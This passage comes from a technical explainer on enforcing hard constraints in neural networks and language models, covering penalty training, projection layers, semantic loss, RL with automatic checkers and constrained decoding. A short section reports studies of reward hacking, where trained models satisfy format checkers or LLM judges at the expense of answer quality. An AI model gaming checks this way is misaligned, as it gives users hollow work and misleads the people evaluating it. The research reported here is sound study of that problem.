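All these experiments kept the model from using other programs, which is an unnatural restriction for most of the tasks. A running total takes one line of code, and a formula with 25 variables has about 34 million assignments, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier work in which models that could not write out a long puzzle solution move by move could write a short Python program that produced it. The scores are fair estimates of how a model working alone does on these tasks and good evidence against relying on one for exact work, but they are a poor guide to a system in which the model can run code, call a solver or have its output checked.

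Using a tool also changes which errors matter. Sinha and colleagues note that even calling the right tools requires reliable execution from the model. In an optimization problem, the model must translate the request into variables and constraints before a solver can start. Earlier benchmarks test this skill, which *ConstraintBench* deliberately leaves out. If the model omits the rule that opening one warehouse requires opening another, the solver will return a plan that is provably optimal for the problem as the model wrote it but may break that rule.

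## Training with penalties and rewards for compliance

Planning first, revising and trying again gave only limited or uneven help in Vasileva's tests, which left better training as the main remedy for a model working alone. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training examples. The simplest way to include a constraint is a penalty, a term that raises the loss when an output breaks the constraint:

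total loss = task loss + r × violation

The weight r sets how heavily training penalizes a violation. Penalties can cut violations by a factor of a hundred but usually leave some, and raising r removes only part of the cause of the remaining violations.

### What a finite weight can achieve

Suppose a model has a single output x, the task loss is (x − 1)², and the constraint requires x to be 0. With a squared penalty, the total loss is

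(x − 1)² + r × x²

The combined loss, (x − 1)² + rx², is smallest where its slope, 2(x − 1) + 2rx, equals zero, which gives x = 1/(1 + r). A penalty weight of r = 9 leaves x at 0.1 and a weight of 99 leaves it at 0.01, but no finite weight brings it to 0. The slope of x² approaches 0 as x does, so a very small violation adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the task loss still falls as x moves toward 1.

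A penalty of r times the absolute value of x avoids this, because its slope stays at r as x approaches 0. For positive x, the total slope is 2(x − 1) + r, so the minimum is at x = 1 − r/2. Once r reaches 2, the penalty is at least as steep as the task loss at zero, and the answer is exactly 0. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) state that a linear penalty can be exact at a large enough finite weight, while a squared penalty is generally exact only as the weight goes to infinity. They add that deep learning practice largely ignores this difference. A linear penalty still does not guarantee exactness by itself, since the required weight depends on how steep the task loss is, and training may stop before it reaches the minimum.

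A small neural network can follow the squared-penalty formula closely. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, trained networks to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 under the rule that y must not exceed x, which the data break almost everywhere. Adding a penalty reduced the average violation from 0.822 to 0.008, a factor of 103. The formula predicts a factor of 101 if the weight was 100, as in the paper's two preceding examples.

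Their main test was a simulated distillation column that separates two refrigerants. From three settings, such as the feed rate, a network predicts the flows and compositions that come out. A physics-informed network adds a squared penalty for breaking physical equations, here the rules that what goes in must come out and that fractions must sum to 1. Iftakher and colleagues varied the weight for a set of six equations and for a subset of four that are linear in the outputs. The table gives the mean squared error and the average violation on data held back from training:

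| Penalty weight | Error, six equations | Violation, six equations | Error, four equations | Violation, four equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000004 | 0.239 | 0.00019 | 0.0069 |
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.205 | 0.00031 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.109 | 0.00032 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.0034 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 |

With six equations, raising the penalty weight steadily reduced violations but worsened the fit. Part of this conflict probably comes from the data, which seem to violate some of the equations as written. The network without a penalty matched the data almost perfectly and still violated the equations by 0.239 on average.

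The four linear equations hold in the data to about nine decimal places, so fitting the data perfectly would also have satisfied the equations. Yet violations remained at every penalty weight. They were lowest near a weight of 1, and a weight of 100 did hardly better than no penalty. The remaining violations must come from imperfect training, which a heavier penalty can make worse. In the one-number example, plain gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 1/(1 + r), so a weight of 999 requires steps so small that the rest of the model would learn very slowly. Modern optimizers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

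### Staying close to a reference model

Language models usually learn constraints through reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a program or another model scores them with a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often also penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes this penalty when training models to produce structured data.

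This closeness term limits what a penalty can do. Let v₀ be the reference model's violation rate on some prompt, v the new rate, L the penalty for a violation and b the weight on closeness. If all other rewards are equal, training should maximize

−L × v − b × [v ln(v/v₀) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − v₀))]

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Setting the slope with respect to v to zero gives

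v/(1 − v) = v₀/(1 − v₀) × exp(−L/b)

The penalty multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−L/b). Suppose a reference model has a 20 percent violation rate, or odds of 0.25, and the penalty L is five times the closeness weight b. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the new odds are 0.00168 and the new rate is about 0.17 percent. The rate falls by a factor of more than 100, but about 1,700 outputs in a million still violate the constraint. Reducing that to one in a million would require a penalty about 12.4 times the closeness weight, and no finite ratio reduces it to zero.

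The effective penalty is smaller if the assumption about other rewards fails and invalid answers earn more on some other score. This could happen if judges like a fluent answer that runs over the word limit. An advantage of 2b for invalid answers would cut the exponent from 5 to 3 and leave about 12,300 failures in a million.

Some developers drop the closeness term. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, set its weight to zero when they trained base models to reason before answering. The formula then puts no floor under the violation rate, and perfect training would reduce it as far as the model allows. Softmax still keeps the rate above zero under plain sampling, but training slows down long before softmax becomes the limit.

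### Fewer violations, weaker correction

A model trained with penalties learns to avoid violations from the violations it produces, so the training signal weakens as violations become rarer. Suppose a single score z sets the violation rate v through the logistic formula v = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A small change in z then changes v by v(1 − v) times that amount. This factor is 0.16 at a violation rate of 20 percent and about 0.001 at 0.1 percent, so the training signal is about 160 times weaker at the lower rate. With a fixed step size, the violation rate eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as much training.

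Sampling adds to the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt, 16 in their case, and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. At a violation rate of 20 percent, about 97 percent of such groups contain at least one violation. At 0.1 percent, only 1.6 percent do. In the rest, all the answers earn the same reward for compliance, so comparing them gives the model no training signal about it. The same happens when a task is so hard that every answer fails. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) identifies groups with identical rewards as one failure of the standard method and addresses it partly by sampling at several temperatures, so that the answers differ more. This improved compliance for models with 2 billion and 3 billion parameters, most of all on complex instructions, but it can't supply violations that the model hardly ever produces.

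Ordinary penalties have a similar weakness, which Wiedemann and colleagues call constraint drift. Once an output is valid, its penalty and the penalty's slope are both zero. Later steps that improve the fit to the data can then make the output invalid again, and the penalty takes effect only after that happens. In a test with no data to fit, a penalty-trained network reached a valid state within about 2,000 steps and then stopped changing. This supports their explanation that drift requires a competing goal, which practical training nearly always has.

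### Valid at the training points, invalid between them

A training loss is an average over the inputs used in training, so even a penalty of zero shows only that the model met the constraint on those inputs.

Wiedemann and colleagues tested a penalty by training networks to fit a curve that must never slope downward. The networks learned from 100 noisy observations, some from a stretch where the true curve dips slightly. The researchers applied the penalty at 200 evenly spaced points, then checked the slope at 10,000. Over 100 training runs with different random starts, networks trained without the penalty sloped the wrong way at 24 percent of the points, compared with 0.6 percent for networks trained with it. The average violation was only about a millionth, which would be negligible for a preference, but as a hard constraint the rule failed in 98 of the 100 runs.

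The researchers also tried a network built from sine waves, which can bend more sharply between neighboring points. In the run they show, the penalty at the training points fell almost to zero, but violations persisted between them. All ten penalty-trained networks of this kind broke the rule somewhere, on average at 1.6 percent of the points. Their worst downward slopes averaged 0.38, about a thousand times steeper than with the smoother network.

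Denser training points help when there is one input, but the number of points needed rises quickly as inputs are added. In a related test, the networks had to produce bowl-shaped surfaces with two to five inputs. Each training step applied the penalty at 10,000 newly chosen points. On a grid, that would be 100 points along each side for two inputs and about six for five. The penalty failed in every run, for every number of inputs. The researchers' own method trains a second network that can output only valid slopes or curvatures, and trains the main network to match it, so some correction continues even after violations disappear. With this method, all five runs with two inputs and three of the five with three inputs had no measured violations, but every run with four or five inputs had some.

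Wiedemann and colleagues caution that even their clean results are measurements at a finite number of points, not proofs. Prompts to a language model vary in far more than five ways, and prompts that differ by only a few letters, such as "seat four people" and "seat fourteen people", can need quite different answers.

### Layers that correct numerical outputs

When the output is a list of numbers, engineers can add a final step, called a projection layer, that moves the numbers to nearby values that satisfy the constraints. The layer runs on every output, including those for inputs that never came up in training. Suppose two outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂/2 = 10 and the network produces 4 and 6. Then y₁ + y₂/2 is 7, which is 3 short. The smallest correction adds 2.4 to y₁ and 1.2 to y₂, giving 6.4 and 7.2, and 6.4 + 3.6 is exactly 10. For equations that are linear in the outputs, one formula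 gives this correction for any input.

In the distillation test with six equations, the projection layer of Iftakher and colleagues left an average violation of about 0.0000002. Training with a penalty weight of 100 instead gave nearly the same prediction error but a violation some 18,000 times larger. With the four linear equations, the layer also fitted the data better than the network without constraints, so a guarantee need not reduce accuracy when the data are consistent with the constraints.

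Inequalities are harder, because the layer must work out which of them to act on. CAffNet, which Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *CAffNet*, handles any number of linear inequalities, even if they change with the input. It works as follows:

1. If the network's raw output satisfies every constraint, CAffNet keeps it.
2. Otherwise, it takes subsets of the constraints and computes, for each subset, a point that lies on all of those boundaries where such a point exists.
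3. It discards the points that break any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output.

Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if a valid output exists for the input and the constraints change continuously with the input. The result is then valid for every input, apart from rounding. A second trained network can shift the points along the boundaries, so the answer need not be the one closest to the first projection of the raw output.

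On 1,000 optimization problems with five outputs, three equations and five inequalities, a network trained with a penalty weight of 100 violated the equations every time, by 0.016 on average. CAffNet had no violations. It took about 1,298 milliseconds for the whole set, compared with 1.2 for the penalty-trained network and 25,707 for a conventional solver. Most of the extra time presumably goes into trying the subsets, of which there are 1,023 if each equation counts as two inequalities. A lighter version that tries fewer subsets took 714 milliseconds and also had no violations.

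The layer works best if it is in place during training. In a simulation of a wheeled robot steering around obstacles, the penalty-trained network caused collisions, while CAffNet brought the robot close to its goal without any. When the researchers attached the layer to a network trained without it, the commands were safe but left the robot stuck beside an obstacle. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee covers only the constraints someone has written down, so the layer cannot protect against an obstacle missing from the map.

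Curved constraints usually have no formula for the correction. HardNet++, the method of Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replaces them with straight-line approximations around the current output, takes a cautious step toward satisfying those, and repeats. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step if several conditions hold:

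- A valid output exists.
- The constraints, and the total violation, change smoothly and at a bounded rate.
- The steps are cautious enough for that rate.
- The total violation has no flat spots except where it is as small as possible, so the procedure can't get stuck at an invalid point.

HardNet++'s guarantee holds only in the limit of many steps. In a robot planning task with 50 variables and 80 constraints, it took 500 steps per output. Over 100 starting positions, the average error in the robot's equations of motion was 0.0013 for HardNet++ and 0.0085 for a penalty-trained network. The largest errors were 0.058 and 0.209, respectively. Whether an error of 0.058 is acceptable depends on the tolerance in the specification.

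Other layers have different requirements. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) proposes a layer that pulls outputs toward a known point inside the valid region. The region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two valid outputs contains only valid outputs. Ordinary projection sends many different invalid outputs to the same boundary point, which weakens the training signal for telling them apart, and the soft-radial layer avoids this. In *DiffSlack*, Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) plan car routes under 200 curved constraints, but their convergence result holds only if the network's raw output is already close to a valid one. They therefore train first with penalties and switch on the layer later.

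| Layer | Constraints | Main conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAffNet (Zhao and colleagues) | Linear | A valid output exists for every input | Every output valid |
| Soft-radial (Schneider and Kuhn) | Convex region | A known point inside the region | Every output strictly inside |
| HardNet++ (Goertzen and colleagues) | Curved | Smoothness, cautious steps, no false flat spots | Violation approaches zero with more steps |
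| DiffSlack (Wang and colleagues) | Curved inequalities | Raw output already near a valid one | Local convergence only |

### Why text has no such correction

All these layers make small adjustments to numbers, but text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted this way. Token IDs are only labels, so token 4,817 is not slightly less than token 4,818 in any useful sense, and no output lies between the word "four" and the digit 4.

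Correcting a model's probabilities so that they satisfy a constraint on average doesn't guarantee that the text drawn from them will satisfy it. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, must each work exactly one of two night shifts. If a model assigns each shift independently, with probability one half for each nurse, then each nurse works one shift on average, as the rule requires. But half of the rosters it draws give both shifts to the same nurse.

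A program could search for the valid text that differs from the model's output in the fewest tokens, but that text may have a different meaning. For example, the smallest repair to an invalid booking record could delete the number of guests if the schema makes that field optional. For a circuit, finding the nearest valid design can be as hard as designing one. Blocking invalid tokens while the model writes, instead of repairing the output afterward, is the closer counterpart of projection.

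Discrete tokens also make training with penalties difficult. A penalty can guide a network when a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the output. With text, such a change usually leaves the chosen tokens as they are and occasionally replaces one outright, so the violation has no useful gradient. Researchers mainly get around this by computing the loss from the probabilities before any token is drawn, or by sampling complete outputs and rewarding those that comply.

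### Semantic loss

Jingyi Xu and colleagues took the first of these routes in 2018 with semantic loss, which penalizes a model according to the total probability it gives to valid outputs. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives the formula for a network that predicts several values y₁ to yₙ from an input x:

semantic loss = −log Σ P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x), with the sum over all valid combinations

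*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses the small example of a traffic light whose red and green lights must not both be on. Suppose a network gives red a probability of 0.6 and green 0.5. The valid combinations are red alone (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), green alone (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) and neither (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). They add up to 0.7, so the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Lowering either probability reduces the loss smoothly, although the lights can only be on or off.

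For a language model, the sum over valid outputs is 1 minus the violation rate, so semantic loss is −log(1 − violation rate). This penalty is unusually direct because it measures the violation rate itself rather than a proxy. A violation rate of 20 percent gives a loss of 0.22, and a rate of 0.1 percent gives a loss of 0.001. The loss reaches zero only if the violation rate does, which softmax doesn't allow, and the training signal weakens near zero, as it does for other penalties. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* accordingly treats semantic loss as a soft constraint, with a weight to balance it against the task, and contrasts it with a layer that builds the constraint into the prediction itself.

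The main obstacle is computing the sum, which is the normalizing constant of exact conditioning. Pachet and Roy's construction shows that computing this constant is #P-hard in general. For a logical rule about a modest number of values, a program can convert the rule in advance into a form that makes the sum quick to compute. No comparable method exists for arbitrary rules about long texts.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea to language models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) writes constraints as logical formulas about a model's predictions and shows that ordinary next-token training is a special case of semantic loss. In that case, the constraint is that every token match the training text, so only one output counts as valid. The paper calls it a puzzle that training on such narrow constraints produces models that satisfy much richer ones. A model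 learns most of what it knows about brackets and grammar from ordinary training text, before anyone adds a penalty.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

In the second route, the model writes complete answers, a checker tests them, and the result becomes the reward. This needs no sum over outputs and works for any constraint a program can check, however awkward its formula.

Pyatkin and colleagues built their training prompts by attaching one or more constraints to ordinary requests, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Short Python functions checked each constraint, and the reward was a weighted sum over them. The constraints came from 29 new types and the 25 types in IFEval, an established test. To find out what carried over to new constraints, the researchers wrote IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 types absent from training, such as keeping two statements for every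 question. The table shows the scores of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after this stage:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, formatting | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
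| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The model learned more than the particular rules it had practiced, but training reduced failures much more on familiar constraints. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 59 percent on IFEval and by 26 percent on IFBench. Counting improved least, which fits Vasileva's finding that rules requiring a running count are among the first to fail.

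Models did better on both tests after training on up to five or six constraints per prompt, although the test prompts had at most three. When a limit on the number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test, scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as matching ranges, and often better. If a model had learned "at most N sentences" as a general rule, the choice of N would not have affected its scores.

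Under the weighted sum, an answer that meets four of five equally weighted constraints receives 80 percent of the full reward, although it is invalid. Rewarding only complete success would match the specification, but models so rarely meet many constraints at once that most groups of answers would receive no reward and so provide no training signal.

Much of the gain probably comes from making the model's occasional successes more frequent. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models' scores on IFEval rose by over 20 percent when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The models could already produce these valid answers, and reinforcement learning can make such answers more likely on the first attempt, but it has no successes to reinforce on a task where the model always fails.

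Developers now use this kind of training as a standard stage. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes 14,000 prompts, each with two to six constraints that Python code checks. For conversations, it adds requirements that a language model must judge, such as avoiding shellfish dishes after the user has mentioned an allergy. Because the judge can be wrong, this reward teaches the model to satisfy the judge, which does not always mean satisfying the constraint.

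### Compliance at the expense of the task

Exact checkers have the opposite weakness. They judge the constraint correctly but measure nothing else. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, most models write a decent recipe but repeat some words. Pyatkin and colleagues found that after training with these checkers, models tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. The AlpacaEval score also fell by more than a third, which is consistent with that finding. The researchers suggest adding a reward for overall quality.

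*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured the trade-off between constraint satisfaction and response quality in five setups, using models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Standard training raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On prompts where training had turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by about 2 points. CALIF, a corrected method that calibrates the reward against a reference, kept quality at 4.6 but raised constraint satisfaction only to 34.6, so over half of the apparent gain in compliance disappeared once the model also had to answer the question properly.

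The choice of constraints also matters. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) have models draft documents from an outline, with each constraint attached to a particular section and further requirements for the main task. This in effect moved part of the task into the specification, where the reward could count it. Training on these prompts led to much less reward hacking (high scores without good work) than training on the simpler constraints of Pyatkin and colleagues.

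When a format has a complete schema, training can use a checker for that schema. Tuccio and colleagues describe an earlier method, Schema Reinforcement Learning (2025), that rewards a model according to a detailed report from a JSON validator. The trained model should then produce fewer invalid records, which saves time even in a system that checks every record. If the chance of a valid record for a prompt rises from 25 to 45 percent, a program that generates outputs until one passes needs an average of 2.2 attempts instead of 4.

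In GrammarRL, Tuccio and colleagues rely on the decoder, not training, to make answers valid. The decoder blocks invalid tokens during training, so every sampled answer is valid and the reward can focus on content. The reward favors answers to which the original model assigns high probability and from which the input can be reconstructed. On three tasks, including picking out the names of people and organizations in a text, this training raised scores by 9.8 points on average over the original model with the same tokens blocked.

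## Decoding that blocks every invalid token, from schemas to logic circuits

Constrained decoding, the method that GrammarRL uses to block invalid tokens, needs no training of its own and works with any model whose next-token probabilities a program can change. But it also needs a program that can check unfinished outputs, and for some constraints nobody knows how to write a fast one.

### The algorithm

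Constrained decoding adds a program, often called a constraint engine, to the usual loop:

1. The model computes a probability for every token, given the prompt and the text so far.
2. The engine works out which tokens still allow a valid ending. It allows the end marker only if the text is already a valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
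4. The decoder picks a token, greedily or at random, and adds it to the text. Unless it picked the end marker, it returns to step 1.

If s is the text so far and v is an allowed token, the new probability of v is

P(v | s) / Σ P(w | s), with the sum over all allowed tokens w

Suppose a restaurant's schema requires a record with a single field, "guests", which holds a whole number from 1 to 20. To keep the example small, the record contains no spaces, and each digit and each quoted word is one token. The model's probabilities below are invented:

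| Text so far | Model's main candidates | Allowed tokens | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.5, `{` 0.4 | `{` | `{` 1 |
| `{` | `"guests"` 0.7, `"name"` 0.2 | `"guests"` | `"guests"` 1 |
| `{"guests"` | `:` 0.99 | `:` | `:` 1 |
| `{"guests":` | `"four"` 0.6, `4` 0.3, `2` 0.1 | `1` to `9` | `4` 0.75, `2` 0.25 |
| `{"guests":2` | `}` 0.6, `5` 0.3, `0` 0.1 | `}` and `0` | `}` 0.86, `0` 0.14 |
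| `{"guests":2}` | end marker 0.9, `,` 0.1 | end marker | end marker 1 |

In the fourth row, the model assigns the highest probability to the word "four", which the schema forbids. The decoder then happens to draw 2 instead of 4. In the next row, the engine blocks 5 because 25 is too large but allows 0 because 20 is within the limit, and the finished record is valid.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that draws a token first and tests only that one. If the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again. Each valid token has the same chance of being chosen as it would if the decoder tested the whole vocabulary first. The decoder usually needs only a few draws, and none of them requires running the model again.

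### Conditions for the guarantee

The decoder's result is valid, however poor the model's probabilities are, if an empty text can begin a valid output, each step keeps a valid ending possible, and the decoder stops only when the output is valid.

**The engine must correctly determine whether a partial output can still become valid.** An ordinary checker would reject `{"guests":2` because the closing brace is missing, although one more token would make the record valid. An engine that is too lenient can let invalid outputs through, while one that is too strict allows only valid outputs but blocks some of them.

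**Generation must never reach a dead end**, a partial output that has broken no rule but has no valid completion. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the eight-queens puzzle, in which eight queens must stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Checking after each placement that no two queens attack each other does not prevent dead ends. On a 4 × 4 board, queens in column 1 of the first row and column 3 of the second row pass this check, but they attack every square in the third row.

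With this test, a search for all 92 solutions on the full board examines 15,720 placements instead of 16,777,216. The search can go back and move a queen, but a language model's decoder normally can't take back a token. An exact test of whether the output so far can still reach a valid ending would prevent dead ends, as long as the vocabulary includes every individual character the output may need. For a hard puzzle, though, such a test amounts to solving the puzzle at every step.

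**The output must end within the length limit.** If a schema allows strings of any length, a model can keep writing inside one until it runs out of tokens. Each token is a valid continuation, but the record is cut off before it is complete, so it is invalid. Without further measures, the guarantee covers only outputs that reach the end marker. An engine can also block tokens that leave too little room to finish, if it can calculate the length of the shortest valid ending.

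### Automata, grammars and real schemas

For simple formats, engines use a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each character. An automaton for the numbers from 1 to 20 has one state for "read a 1", after which any digit may follow, and another for "read a 2", after which only 0 may follow. Some states mark a valid place to stop. Before generation starts, the engine can remove the dead ends, which are states that cannot lead to a valid stopping place.

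A fixed set of states can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth, but a context-free grammar can describe them because its rules may refer to themselves. For example, a value can be a list whose items are also values. The engine keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Both automata and grammars allow efficient tests of partial outputs. One token may contain several characters, such as a quotation mark followed by a brace, so the engine has to process the characters one by one.

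Translating a JSON schema into such rules is difficult, and engines support the language only in part. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from GitHub, commercial interfaces and other real sources, and tested six engines after setting aside the easiest and the hardest schemas. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error or a crash.
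- Empirical coverage is the share for which the outputs in the experiment were valid.
- True coverage is the share for which the engine allows every valid record and blocks every invalid one.

A guarantee needs true coverage, or at least the part of it that requires blocking every invalid record. No experiment can measure true coverage, because a schema usually has infinitely many possible records. Empirical coverage is a weak substitute. Geng and colleagues generated one greedy output per schema, so an engine that failed to block some invalid records still passed if the model happened to write a valid one. They also counted a schema as a failure if preparing it or generating the output took more than 40 seconds.

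The table gives declared and empirical coverage for 1,976 schemas of medium size and 1,240 large ones. The open-source engines all worked with a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, while OpenAI's service used the company's own model:

| Method | Medium, declared | Medium, empirical | Large, declared | Large, empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 alone | 100% | 38% | 100% | 13% |
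| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than the model alone, mainly because it ran out of time. OpenAI's service accepted few schemas but nearly always produced valid records for those it accepted. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a conservative choice of features. On the simpler schemas that describe function calls, empirical coverage was between 86 and 96 percent for all six engines, and 90 percent for the model alone. These results date from January 2025, so developers have had nearly two years to improve the engines.

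Geng and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring true coverage. They used a test suite published by the maintainers of JSON Schema, in which each schema comes with examples of valid and invalid records, and checked whether each open-source engine could generate the valid records and would block the invalid ones. XGrammar failed to process a schema in only 3 of the suite's 45 categories, but it let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 categories and let through an invalid record in one. An engineer notices a rejected schema immediately, but a failure to block invalid records causes no error message and may go unnoticed for weeks if the model happens to write valid records on its own.

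Constrained decoding can save time. When only one token is possible, like the colon in the booking record, the engine can write it without running the model. On the function-call schemas, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone, but the engine in llama.cpp took 30.0.

### Models that fill positions out of order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. The usual test doesn't work for them because the text so far may have gaps. Blocking invalid tokens separately at each blank fails too. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but choosing each character independently can produce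 "..".

The method applies to any constraint that a finite automaton can express. At each step, the program works backward from the end of the text and, for every position and automaton state, adds up the probabilities of all valid ways to fill the rest. This sum is the completion probability, which is intractable for language models in general. It is easy to compute here because, within one step, a diffusion model predicts each blank independently of what it puts in the others. The program can then sample a complete valid text with exactly the right probability for that step. The final text is always valid, but because a full run takes many steps, its probability is not the one that exact conditioning would give.

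On a test of function calls, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.9 to 71.5 percent with greedy decoding and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent with random sampling. It added less than 5 percent to the running time.

*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, LAVE, for the grammars that programming languages need. An earlier technique assumed that each blank could hold any number of tokens, so it could accept a closing parenthesis after "for (" and a single blank, even though a for loop in C needs at least two semicolons in between. LAVE samples up to ten ways of filling the blanks before a proposed token and accepts the token if a parser finds that at least one of them can lead to a valid program. A success proves that a valid ending exists, but LAVE sometimes rejects a good token because all ten samples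 can fail even when another filling would work. After five rejections in a row, it falls back on the last filling that passed.

With LAVE, 99.0 to 99.7 percent of single attempts at JSON were valid, depending on the model, compared with 85.4 to 89.9 percent without constraints. For Java, only 90.9 to 93.3 percent were valid. Zhang and colleagues found that this was mainly due to the 256-token limit, which their definition of a reliable constraint does not account for.

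### Circuits built from the output backward

The hard constraint on a logic circuit is that it must compute a given function. The usual formats list a circuit's gates starting from the inputs. The function specifies only the outputs, so a decoder that writes in this order can't test anything until it reaches an output gate, and by then the mistake may be many tokens back. Li and colleagues' Circuit Transformer starts from the outputs instead.

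The circuit begins as a single placeholder connected to the output. Each token replaces one placeholder with an input, an inverted input, an AND gate or a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output inverted). Each new gate adds two placeholders for its inputs, and the circuit is complete when no placeholders remain. With N inputs, there are only 2N + 2 tokens, apart from special markers.

To evaluate an unfinished circuit, Li and colleagues add a third value, U, for "unknown", and assign it to every placeholder. Inverting U gives U. An AND gate with inputs 1 and U outputs U, because the result depends on the unknown value. With inputs 0 and U, it outputs 0, whatever the placeholder becomes. After each candidate token, the engine evaluates the circuit on all 2ᴺ combinations of inputs. It allows the token if every output is either U or the value the function requires.

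Take the function of two inputs, a and b, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it must output 0, 1, 1 and 0. In the table, a question mark stands for a placeholder, and the decoder fills the left side of each gate first:

| Token | Circuit so far | Output on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Tokens blocked at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | ? | U U U U | |
| AND | ? AND ? | U U U U | a, b, not a, not b |
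| NAND | (? NAND ?) AND ? | U U U U | a, b, not a, not b |
| a | (a NAND ?) AND ? | U U U U | none |
| b | (a NAND b) AND ? | U U U 0 | a, not b |
| NAND | (a NAND b) AND (? NAND ?) | U U U 0 | a, b, not a, not b |
| not a | (a NAND b) AND (not a NAND ?) | U U 1 0 | a, b |
| not b | (a NAND b) AND (not a NAND not b) | 0 1 1 0 | a, b, not a |

At the fourth token, for example, "not b" would make the first NAND gate output 0 on the input 10. The final AND gate would then also output 0, whatever its other side became, but the function requires 1. The engine detects this three tokens before the circuit is complete. The decoder could also have chosen "not a" at that step, which would have made the NAND gate output 1 on every input. That choice is pointless but harmless.

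Decoding can never reach a dead end. A gate with two unknown inputs has an unknown output, so replacing a placeholder with such a gate leaves the circuit's outputs unchanged. Li and colleagues use this to prove that at least two tokens are always available. A circuit that passes the test can also always become a valid one. Each placeholder occurs only once in the circuit, so when an output is unknown, some placeholder values would make it 0 and others would make it 1. For every combination of inputs, some placeholder values therefore give the required output. These values define a function for each placeholder, and AND gates with inversion can build any function.

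In real circuits, one gate often feeds several others. The Circuit Transformer repeats such a gate for each use, then merges gates that compute the same function. If a circuit has several outputs, the model builds the part for each output in turn and merges the parts in the same way. Every valid circuit can be written in this form, so blocking invalid tokens excludes none of them in principle, but the repetition makes some sequences very long.

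### Results on 20,480 circuits

Li and colleagues trained a model with 88 million parameters, small by current standards, to rewrite circuits with eight inputs and two outputs so that they use fewer gates. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ different functions with that many inputs and outputs. The training data came from 15 million random circuits, each paired with a smaller version produced by Resyn2, a standard sequence of optimization steps. Training took 75 hours on one consumer graphics card.

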